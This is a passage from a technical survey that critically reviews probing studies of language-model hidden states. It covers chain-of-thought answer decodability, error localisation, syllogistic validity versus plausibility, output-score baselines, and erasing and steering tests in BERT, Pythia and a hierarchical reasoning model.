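A chain of thought often names several candidate answers before settling on one. Just before the model writes "square", its hidden state must favour "square" as the next word, even if the final answer will be "round". A probe for the final answer could pick up this upcoming word instead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals by training two probes on the same hidden states, one for the candidate about to appear and one for the final answer.

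Their main task was a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the prompt, in the same role. They used only correct solutions and probed the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, at a point where the chain had not yet named the right one. For a hidden state x and a candidate with vector aₖ, the probe's score is

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

where U and V are learned matrices with four rows each. Once the candidates are fixed, each score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. With K candidates, the effect of interest is

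gap = (accuracy on next candidate − 1/(K − 1)) − (accuracy on final answer − 1/K)

The baseline for the next candidate is higher because that candidate is always wrong here, so a probe could score higher just by ruling out the correct one.

| Model and task | Next candidate (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.70 |
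| Llama 3.1 8B, artificial puzzles | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.51 |

The logical deduction problems had too few suitable positions, so that row includes some where the chain had already named the answer.

The final answer did become readable at the end. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39% at four tokens before, and 86% at one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy was back to 39%. Readers of a study that reported only the peak could easily mistake it for the point when Qwen decided on its answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similarly short range when it predicted each of the next eight tokens from a hidden state. Accuracy dropped with distance, especially on MMLU and GPQA. Predictions reached further ahead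 only in tasks such as parity, where the chain follows a regular pattern.

A weak signal for the final answer may have been present earlier. Han and colleagues tested how strong a signal had to be for the probe to find it by adding the correct candidate's vector to Qwen's hidden states. The probe's accuracy was 31.7% with the vector at a tenth of full strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% when they added nothing. The real states could contain an even weaker signal, or one that doesn't resemble the added vector.

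The order reversed on MMLU, where Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and used an attention probe over the whole text so far. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above the baseline before any letter appeared in the reasoning. On the 102 questions Qwen got wrong, this probe gave Qwen's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was reading the model's choice.

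The two leads are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain while the next letter keeps changing. The cause of the reversal is also unclear. Difficulty is a plausible cause, because Llama scored at chance on the artificial puzzles without a chain, whereas many MMLU questions need only recall. But the model, the positions and the probe changed along with the task. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but it failed because their probes for the next candidate did not train properly on the artificial puzzles.

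In a smaller test, they found signs that the range of tokens a probe reads matters. They probed a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, using only the latest 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the chain, the probe's accuracy was 29.4%, while always guessing the most common letter would have scored 26.7%. Boppana and colleagues averaged 64% over the chain on the same model using the full text. Perhaps the answer is readable mainly at a few earlier tokens, such as those of the question, which a short window misses.

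### Finding the step that went wrong

Other probes predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained one on the hidden state after the first written step of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to maths problems. It had an AUROC of 0.79, while a TF-IDF classifier on the text of that step reached 0.59. They interpret the difference as error awareness that the model conceals. However, the hidden state also depends on the problem, which the step's text may not repeat, so the probe may just have recognised hard problems. When they compared solutions to the same problem, wrong ones did receive higher error scores than right ones (0.48 against 0.28), but only 18 problems had both kinds, and this comparison scored whole solutions instead of first steps.

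Probes have a much smaller advantage over a stronger text baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. Their text baseline used eleven features of the chain, such as its length and how often it contains checks or retractions. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe reached 0.81 for both, but they had required an improvement of 0.05 in advance, and neither gain was that large.

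They also asked where a wrong chain goes wrong. Let Vₜ be the probability of reaching a correct answer if the model continues from the first t steps. They estimated it by letting the model finish the solution between 4 and 16 times from that point, and then defined

V*ₜ = the highest V at step t or any later step

failing step = the first t for which V*ₜ ≤ 0.1

For example, if a chain sets up the right equation but then makes a sign error and never corrects it, V* is high before the error and near zero from that step on. Some wrong chains have almost no chance of success from the start, and others could still be corrected at the end, so neither kind has a failing step.

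In the smaller model, the typical failing step came 70% of the way through the chain. A rule based only on length can exploit this by always guessing the same fraction f of the way through a chain of L steps:

predicted step = f(L − 1), rounded

On 2,289 failed chains from new problems, this rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to locate that step, with access to the whole chain, did so 46.3% of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five such probes improved on the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups. For the larger model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

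Errors in the data might explain the failure. A restriction to linear boundaries can't, because these probes were small transformers. For about half of the chains, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels were also noisy, and two sets of estimates disagreed about the type of failure in 84 of 815 shared chains. With better data, probes may still be able to read the failing step.

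A probe for correctness also misses some failures more than others. Among the larger model's wrong chains, it assigned at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of those with a failing step and 47% of those that stayed recoverable. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so the ranking depends at least partly on how the probe is trained.

Atanas and Liu (2025), in *A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability*, trained a nonlinear classifier to predict whether each written step was correct in itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B puzzles about the seats and colours of two people, and the classifier read the model's activations at the last five tokens of each step. Its accuracy was above 80% at most layers, even on puzzles with a new logical structure. But they report neither a text baseline nor the share of correct steps. Llama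 solved 67.6% of the puzzles, so most of its steps were presumably right, and a classifier that always answered "correct" might also score well.

### Brackets, truth values and arithmetic

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* appears to compare easy and hard variables directly, because it fitted the same kind of linear probe to three tasks in three models. The probes read the last token of each written step.

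| | Bracket depth | Truth value (PrOntoQA) | Type of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Guess if all labels are equally common | 9% | 50% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.1% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.0% | 91.7% | 74.2% |

Truth value has the highest accuracy but also the fewest labels. For Gemma, the chance-corrected accuracies are 0.80 for bracket depth, 0.83 for truth value and 0.61 for the operation. The correction assumes that all labels are equally common, and the paper doesn't report their actual frequencies.

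The targets also differ in how much of the label already appears in the text. A step in the bracket task reads "Seen {, depth 2", so the depth is written at the position the probe reads, and arithmetic steps usually show their operation too. The truth value of the final statement is the only target that still has to be inferred for most of the chain, yet probes score highest on it.

There are two reasons to doubt this striking result. Every step in a PrOntoQA chain has the same label, so if the split into 80% training and 20% test data divided steps instead of whole problems, a probe could have labelled test steps correctly by recognising chains it had trained on. Three quite different models also scored within 0.1 points of each other, which suggests that uneven labels or some shared feature of the text determined the scores.

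The paper also concludes that there is a gap between what Gemma represents and what it can use, because Gemma solved none of the bracket problems although the probe read the nesting depth with 82% accuracy. But the task was to name the next closing bracket, which depends on the type of the last bracket still open. Nesting depth doesn't determine that type, so even a perfect depth probe would not show that Gemma represented the answer.

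### Will the model follow a wrong step?

Researchers can also train a probe to predict how a model will react to an error in its reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy without the altered step | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
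|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed the error more often on tasks that were harder for it. The kind of error doesn't explain this, because Gemma followed changed numbers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems.

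The probes read the hidden states just before, at and just after the altered step, compressed into 128 numbers. Jia and Mu used 2,000 continuations and five-fold cross-validation, keeping all continuations of a question in the same fold. Without this grouping, accuracy changed by less than two points. Always guessing the most common label, "ignored", would be right about 67% of the time on the three-way task.

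| Target | Best result |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error or not | 79.4% (linear, layer 10) |
| Which of the three reactions | 75.3% (nonlinear, layer 23) |
| Followed the error or not | 86.2% (nonlinear, layer 28) |

On the three-way task, linear probes reached roughly 68% accuracy, about seven points below the nonlinear probe and barely better than always guessing the most common label. This somewhat understates how well they work, because they were trained to give all three reactions equal weight, which can lower accuracy. Linear probes were about as good as nonlinear ones at detecting whether Gemma ignored the error.

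The labels affected accuracy more than the choice of probe did. Three-way accuracy was 99.9% with labels from keyword rules. It fell to 75.0% when Jia and Mu replaced those labels with a language model's judgments and kept the hidden states unchanged. The keyword labels depended on how the step was altered, which the probe could read from the altered text itself.

Task identity may account for much of what remains. Suppose 48% of the 2,000 continuations came from GSM8K and the rest from MMLU. With the rates above, 67% would then ignore the error, as in the real sample. Always predicting "ignored" for GSM8K and "not ignored" for MMLU would be right 76% of the time, only a few points below the probe. The actual mix may differ. Grouping by question doesn't remove this shortcut, but fitting and testing the probes within each task would.

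### Easy questions, hard questions and random answers

The comparison of MMLU with GPQA has a related weakness. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probes only on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA, where average accuracy was 68% for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss. Some of the drop from MMLU may come from the transfer. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference, but that is very little data. The forced answers are more convincing here because they involve no trained probe and their accuracy also started much lower on GPQA.

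Comparing models on the same questions gives a cleaner test. On MMLU, average probe accuracy was 55% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion, 73% at 32 billion and 88% for R1. In the smallest model, the answer became readable mainly in the second half of the chain. So one model can recall an answer that another has to work out by reasoning. The arithmetic results from Kudo and colleagues also fit this pattern, since the values the models had to calculate became reliably readable only during the chain.

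Random sampling could also explain low early accuracy on hard questions. Boppana and colleagues sampled randomly from both models and used each model's own final answer as the label. Suppose R1, given the same GPQA question many times, ends on B in 60% of runs and on C in 40%. At the start of the chain, no probe could predict its answer more than 60% of the time, even with full access to the hidden states. On an easy question where R1 always ends on B, the limit is 100%. Running each question many times would show how close the probe comes to this limit. The same test could be repeated from any later point in the chain, where the words already written narrow down the possible answers.

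## Can a probe read a logical conclusion that the model gets wrong?

When a model answers a logic question correctly, a probe for the conclusion may just be reading the answer that the model is about to give. We can test this on questions the model gets wrong. If a model is about to answer that Max is not cold, and a probe on the same hidden state correctly predicts that Max is cold, the probe must be using something other than the chosen answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera's counterbalanced arguments provide few wrong answers to test, because the models they tested were nearly always right. Models make many more mistakes on arguments whose conclusions follow from the premises but are obviously false.

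### Valid but implausible

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It does not matter whether the premises really are true. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi call a statement plausible if it is true in the real world. One of their examples is valid but has an implausible conclusion:

All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

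If at least one canine exists, the premises imply that it is both a cat and a dog, so the conclusion "some dogs are cats" follows. Judging whether that conclusion is plausible requires recalling one fact, so plausibility is close to a simple variable. Validity is a reasoning variable because it depends on how the two premises combine.

Arguments of this form, with two premises and three terms, are called syllogisms. There are 64 possible combinations of premises, of which 27 lead to a valid conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues filled each combination with ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each, for a total of 1,280 syllogisms. They asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to judge validity, with and without a chain of thought. The table shows the accuracy of their two main models.

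| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Without a chain of thought, both models rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions. To summarise this bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues define

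content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid plausible − accuracy on valid implausible) + (accuracy on invalid implausible − accuracy on invalid plausible)]

The content effect is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the model judges by plausibility alone. For direct answers, it was 0.348 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.213 in Qwen3-14B. A chain of thought reduced it to 0.096 and 0.014, respectively.

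### Two directions with a shared part

To find out how the models represent the two properties, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token before the answer. At each layer, they computed a validity vector by averaging the states for arguments the model labeled valid and subtracting the average for those it labeled invalid. They then gave the model only the conclusions, had it label each one true or false, and built a plausibility vector the same way. Like Noël's directions, both vectors come from averages, not from a trained classifier.

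The validity and plausibility vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the main models, averaged over the layers where the vectors had a strong effect on the answers. As a control, Bertolazzi and colleagues built vectors for two other tasks, telling harmful from harmless instructions and broader terms from narrower ones. These vectors had a cosine similarity of between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector. So having two possible answers in both tasks doesn't by itself explain the overlap between validity and plausibility.

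The controls do not rule out that the vectors may share a component that favours any positive answer, since "valid" and "true" are close in meaning and the model is about to write one of them or its opposite. A task in which the model judges sums as correct or incorrect would be a closer control.

Some of the overlap also comes from the labels. They are the model's own answers, so a valid argument that the model rejects counts as invalid. If the four groups in the table are equally large, 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. If the hidden state has a separate component for plausibility, subtracting the two averages leaves about 35% of that component in the validity vector. The content effect is the same size. With equal groups, the two are exactly equal for any model that calls half of the arguments valid.

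The labels also mean that the validity vector can't show whether the model encodes the right conclusion when it gives the wrong answer. Testing this would take a probe trained on the true labels and tested on the arguments the model misjudges. The dataset suits such a test, since plausible and implausible conclusions are equally common and a probe for plausibility alone would do poorly.

Probes trained on true labels can still respond to the wrong features of a text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a statement and measured how the output of truth probes changed. The probes generally responded to these sentences, but text irrelevant to the statement's truth often changed their output too.

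### Biasing one judgement with the other

Bertolazzi and colleagues then used the vectors for steering. They added the validity vector when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". Steering in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B reversed nearly every answer, while steering in the early layers had almost no effect.

In some late layers, the plausibility vector also reversed many judgements of validity, and the validity vector reversed many judgements of plausibility. This worked in fewer layers of Qwen3-14B, which had the smaller content effect. The two judgements therefore share a direction that can change the answer. But a vector that only makes approving words more likely would have the same effect this late in the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the models confuse the two concepts when they work out the argument.

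Bertolazzi and colleagues then compared alignment and bias across 57 combinations of model, prompting style and prompt wording. A cosine similarity 0.1 higher was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher (p = 0.017). They take this as evidence that entangled representations cause the errors. There is reason for caution because, as calculated above, a larger content effect puts more plausibility into the validity vector by construction, and because the 57 points come from only ten models.

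Chain-of-thought reasoning lowered the content effect in the ten models but did not significantly change the similarity of the vectors (p = 0.625). This suggests that alignment does not fully explain the content effect, because a model can have closely aligned vectors and still judge validity well.

A final experiment comes closest to testing whether the bias hides a correct conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility. If the right conclusion had been present and plausibility had merely overridden it, accuracy should have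 risen much more, unless the added vector also caused errors of its own.

For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a rise from 86.54% to 96.70%, which would fit much better with the model holding a correct conclusion that it doesn't give as its answer. However, the paper also gives 96.70% as this model's accuracy with a chain of thought, so the figure may be a copying error.

### When the answers are at chance

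Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) describe a much wider gap in *When Decodability Is Not Enough*. Five open models did little better than chance at judging validity, but probes decoded it almost perfectly from their hidden states, even on new templates, subject areas and types of inference. The probes are therefore unlikely to have only memorised the wording of one template.

Answers near chance are not typical of language models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Six judged validity with more than 95% accuracy. Five scored below 70%, and the lowest of these was Llama 3.2 1B at 51.9%.

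A score near 50% can also have different causes. The model may be unable to tell which arguments are valid, so its answers are unrelated to validity. Or it may answer "valid" every time because the prompt makes that word more likely, which also gives 50% on a balanced test. In the second case, the model might still give "valid" a higher probability for valid arguments than for invalid ones, though the difference is never large enough to change its answer. A probe would then appear to have found a conclusion that the model lacks, even though the model's output probabilities already reflect it.

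### What the output scores contain

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, set out this problem formally. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final hidden state just before the output matrix, S the scores that the model gives to the candidate answers, and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains for an ideal reader who sees R. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so by the data processing inequality,

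H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

A probe on the final state reads R, while the model's accuracy depends only on Ẑ. The probe and the model could differ because information in R is missing from the scores, or because it is in the scores but is lost when the model picks the highest one.

Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers and scores S = (0, Z − 2). Applied to the Max puzzle, with Z = 1 if Max is cold, it looks like this:

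| Correct answer | Score for "no" | Score for "yes" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | −2 | No |
| Yes | 0 | −1 | No |

The model always answers "no", so it is right half of the time. Suppose the hidden state R equals Z. A probe on R is then always right, even when the model is wrong. But the rule "Max is cold if the score for 'yes' is above −1.5" is also always right, and it uses only the output scores S. In bits, H(Z | R) and H(Z | S) are both 0, while H(Z | Ẑ) is 1, so all of the information about Z is lost when the model picks the answer with the highest score.

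In a real model, a researcher could detect this case without training anything, by computing the AUROC of the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". In the example, that AUROC is 1 even though accuracy is 50%. More generally, researchers need to compare a probe trained on correct labels with a classifier trained on the same labels using only the output scores. Otherwise the probe has two advantages over the model, access to the hidden state and training on the labels, and the comparison can't show which of them matters.

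The inequality applies to ideal readers, and that case tells us little about real language models. The last token's state identifies the whole prompt, so H(Z | R) is zero for any Z that the prompt determines. Two scores with many decimal places may also identify the prompt, in which case an ideal reader could recover Z from them too. The useful comparison is between readers of limited power, as it is for the layers of a network.

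The first part of the inequality has a close counterpart for linear readers. Each output score is a weighted sum of the rescaled final state, so a weighted sum of scores is also a weighted sum of that state. A linear probe on the state can therefore do anything a linear reader can do with the scores. The probe will never be worse given enough data, but it can be worse with little data because it has thousands of weights to fit instead of a handful.

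The comparison makes sense only if S contains just the scores for the possible answers. A model such as gpt-oss-120b has about 70 times as many output scores as numbers in its final state. A linear probe given all these scores could normally reconstruct the state, leaving no gap to measure.

Another common practice is to report a probe's accuracy only on questions the model got wrong. The model's accuracy on these is zero by definition, so even a poor probe will beat it. If the questions are yes-or-no and the probe's training set also contains only errors, the probe can get a perfect score by reading the model's answer and reversing it.

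### Hidden state against output scores

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried the comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small language model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. As in *Legible Failures*, the prompt lists names with tasks, and the model must give one of the tasks. Their prompts list six names, with tasks drawn from 25 possibilities, and include some distracting text before the question. The same test would work for a logical deduction.

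They trained one logistic regression on the final hidden state and another on the 25 task scores, using different prompt templates for training, validation and testing. The table shows how both did on test questions that the model answered incorrectly. A negative difference means that the regression on the task scores had the lower cross-entropy loss.

| Training step | Errors | Accuracy from hidden state | Accuracy from scores | Difference in loss (95% interval) |
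|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 4.7% | 2.6% | −1.81 (−2.05 to −1.56) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 14.0% | 18.1% | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.16) |

At the end of training, the hidden state had no detectable advantage over the scores. But this was a weak test. Both readers were right about as often as random guessing among the six listed tasks (16.7%), so comparing them can't show where the information is. They had only about 20 training examples per task, and the change of template made the problem harder.

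Other measurements from the same model are more consistent with a real gap. On a separate set of questions, a probe at a chosen layer gave the correct task for 225 of the fully trained model's 272 errors, compared with 75 of 330 at step 1,000, early in training. Over all questions, a probe on the fully trained model's final state was right about 38% of the time, and a probe at the best layer was about 32 percentage points more accurate. So a correct answer that is easy to read in the middle of the model may be hard to read at the end, even before the output matrix is applied. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that this doesn't show the information is lost, since later layers may only have changed its form.

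The raw scores also became more informative with training. The correct task had the second-highest score in 12 of the table's 232 errors at step 1,000 and in 43 of 193 at the end. The typical gap between the winning score and the correct one fell from 2.9 to 1.6, but most of the late errors were still not near misses.

### A large gain over an untrained baseline

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report a much larger gap between hidden states and outputs, but they did not train a probe on the output scores. They used a model's hidden states to pick the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. For 50 questions with known answers, they put each candidate answer after the question and saved the hidden state at the answer's last token, from a layer about 70% of the way through the model. For each question, they subtracted the average state for the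 wrong answers from the state for the right one, then averaged these differences over the 50 questions. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose hidden state lay furthest along the resulting direction. A logistic regression trained on the same states came within 2.1 percentage points of this method's accuracy, so the method is in effect a linear probe.

The direction did much better than the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of a candidate answer, both on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

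| Model | ARC, log-probability | ARC, direction | TruthfulQA, log-probability | TruthfulQA, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 61% | 31% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 80% | 40% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% | 29% | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden states contain much more information about correctness than their outputs use, and suggested that models fail to pass it on. But the direction was fitted to 50 labelled questions, while the log-probability score used no labels. The score is also a poor measure of a model's answer, because it rates each candidate without showing the model the alternatives and favours common wording whether or not it is true.

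A fairer baseline would give the model all the options, labelled with letters, and train a small classifier on its scores for those letters, using the same 50 questions. The paper doesn't include this baseline, so its gains show that the direction beats one way of scoring answers but don't establish that the hidden states contain information missing from the output.

On TruthfulQA, a model may encode the truth and still answer with a popular falsehood. But the dataset's true answers may also differ in style from its false ones, for instance by being more cautious, and a direction built from 50 of its questions could capture that style. A classifier given only the wording of the candidate answers would show how well style alone separates true answers from false ones.

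### Does a correctness probe work on new tasks?

If a probe reads correctness in general, it should work on tasks it was not trained on. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by applying a direction built from ARC to other datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to log-probability scoring.

| Test questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
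| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The untrained baseline may inflate the individual gains, but not the gap between the last two rows, because both rows use the same baseline. On TruthfulQA, the direction from ARC was 25 to 37 points less accurate than a direction built from TruthfulQA. The two directions were also close to perpendicular in most models, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.30. The method therefore detects mostly different things on science questions and on misconceptions.

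Changing the format removed the benefit even on factual questions. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the ARC direction to choose one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%.

Other probes are trained to predict, before the model has written anything, whether it will answer correctly. They are not given a candidate answer, so they can detect that the model is likely to get a question wrong but can't identify the right answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained such probes on trivia questions, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also worked on other datasets of factual knowledge, where they predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence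 did. The probes' accuracy stopped improving in the middle layers.

According to Papernotes' *No Answer Needed*, a summary of the study, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.88 on factual datasets but failed to transfer to the school arithmetic of GSM8K. A plausible reason is that success on a trivia question depends mostly on whether the model can recall one fact, and signs of this may be present as soon as it has read the question. Success on an arithmetic problem also depends on steps the model has yet to carry out, and a probe that has learned to recognise familiar facts would not necessarily detect whether those steps will go wrong.

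## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe for "cold" can work equally well whether or not the later layers use what it reads. In Llama 2, for example, the later layers probably don't use "Alice" XOR "not", even though a probe can read it. To test whether the later layers use a variable, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Three ways to intervene

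Let ŵ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Erasing removes the part of the hidden state that lies along ŵ:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The probe then gives every puzzle the same score. If the model's answers get worse, it needed something along that direction. Steering adds a multiple of the vector instead:

h′ = h + λŵ

If the model uses the direction, a positive λ should make the answer "cold" more likely, and a negative λ should make it less likely. Patching replaces the model's state with the state from another puzzle. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, erasing information tests whether it contributes to a behaviour, while patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour. But patching a whole state also brings in everything else from the other puzzle, so it can't show which variable changed the answer.

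Any change to a hidden state can disturb a model, so each test needs a control. The control for erasing is to remove the same number of random directions. The control for steering is to add a random vector of the same length. The control for patching is to use a state from an unrelated run, as Dai and colleagues did in the card puzzles. If the researcher patches only the part of the state along ŵ, the control is to patch only the part along a random direction.

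Steering along a random direction can also change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of six steering strengths, although the probe's direction shifted it much more. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random vectors made some of the larger Qwen models drift towards English. If an experiment compares steering only with no steering, part of the measured effect could therefore come from a general disturbance to the model.

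A random direction can also be too weak a control. In a model whose states have 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance on average, and a probe's direction may account for far more. Erasing the probe's direction would then change the states more, whatever that direction encodes. *Refit the Probe* therefore uses random directions whose variance is within 20% of the variance along the probe's direction. Erasing the probe's direction still had a larger effect than erasing any of 200 such directions.

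### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used an influential version of the erasing test to study whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe can find the same property along another. So they trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and continued until no classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer, which predicted about 94% of words correctly from the unaltered states.

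| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after erasing | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |

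Erasing parts of speech from BERT's vectors did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT clearly uses them. A probe could also read where phrases start, but erasing that information did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them left only 30 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing the property (0.085), although six points are too few to establish much. The result for phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the main test. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% after erasing random directions, so BERT made slight use of this information. BERT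 may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test did not change.

### Readable from the first checkpoint

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran the steering test at eight stages of training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The four families of tasks contrast answer formats. One does only that, and the others add distracting cues, a learned expectation to overcome, or interference from a similar but wrong pattern. Xun trained a probe for each model, stage and task, added its direction to the hidden state, and measured the change in the score of the correct answer relative to the best alternative. The comparison was with random directions of the same length at the same place:

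z = (effect − average random effect) / (standard deviation of random effects)

From step 1,000 onwards, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own answer scores took much longer to become informative. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at step 143,000, the end of training. Steering had no detectable effect, meaning a z between −2 and 2, in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering pushed the answer the wrong way. The only positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 tests would fall outside that range by chance.

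Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of OLMo-2, another family of open models, and found the same pattern in a weaker form. A replication on fewer than three model sizes could count as "weak" at best, under a rule fixed in advance.

Xun concludes that variables become readable long before they become useful for steering. The evidence about steering is limited because neither kind of edit had much effect. Editing along a probe direction changed the answer score by at most 0.016, while a typical random edit changed the largest model's score by 0.033. Xun reports that stronger edits had no more effect. But the study didn't include a direction known to change these answers, so it doesn't show that the test would have detected a variable the model was using.

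The early probe scores also need a baseline. A variable that a probe can read almost perfectly by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, may be visible in the wording of the prompt. Xun did not test this by probing an untrained model. Either way, the targets are closer to simple variables than to reasoning variables.

### Sudoku, mazes and coloured grids

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) applied the erasing test to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters. HRM refines its solution over up to 16 rounds without writing any text. For each cell of the grid, it keeps a low-level and a high-level state, each with 512 numbers. It updates the low-level state more often and feeds the original puzzle into it at each update. It produces its answer from the high-level state.

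The tasks were Sudoku, finding a path through a maze, and ARC-AGI-2, in which the model has to infer from examples how to transform a coloured grid. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the high-level state.

| Task | Variable | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Cell is a clue | 99.6% | 97.2% |
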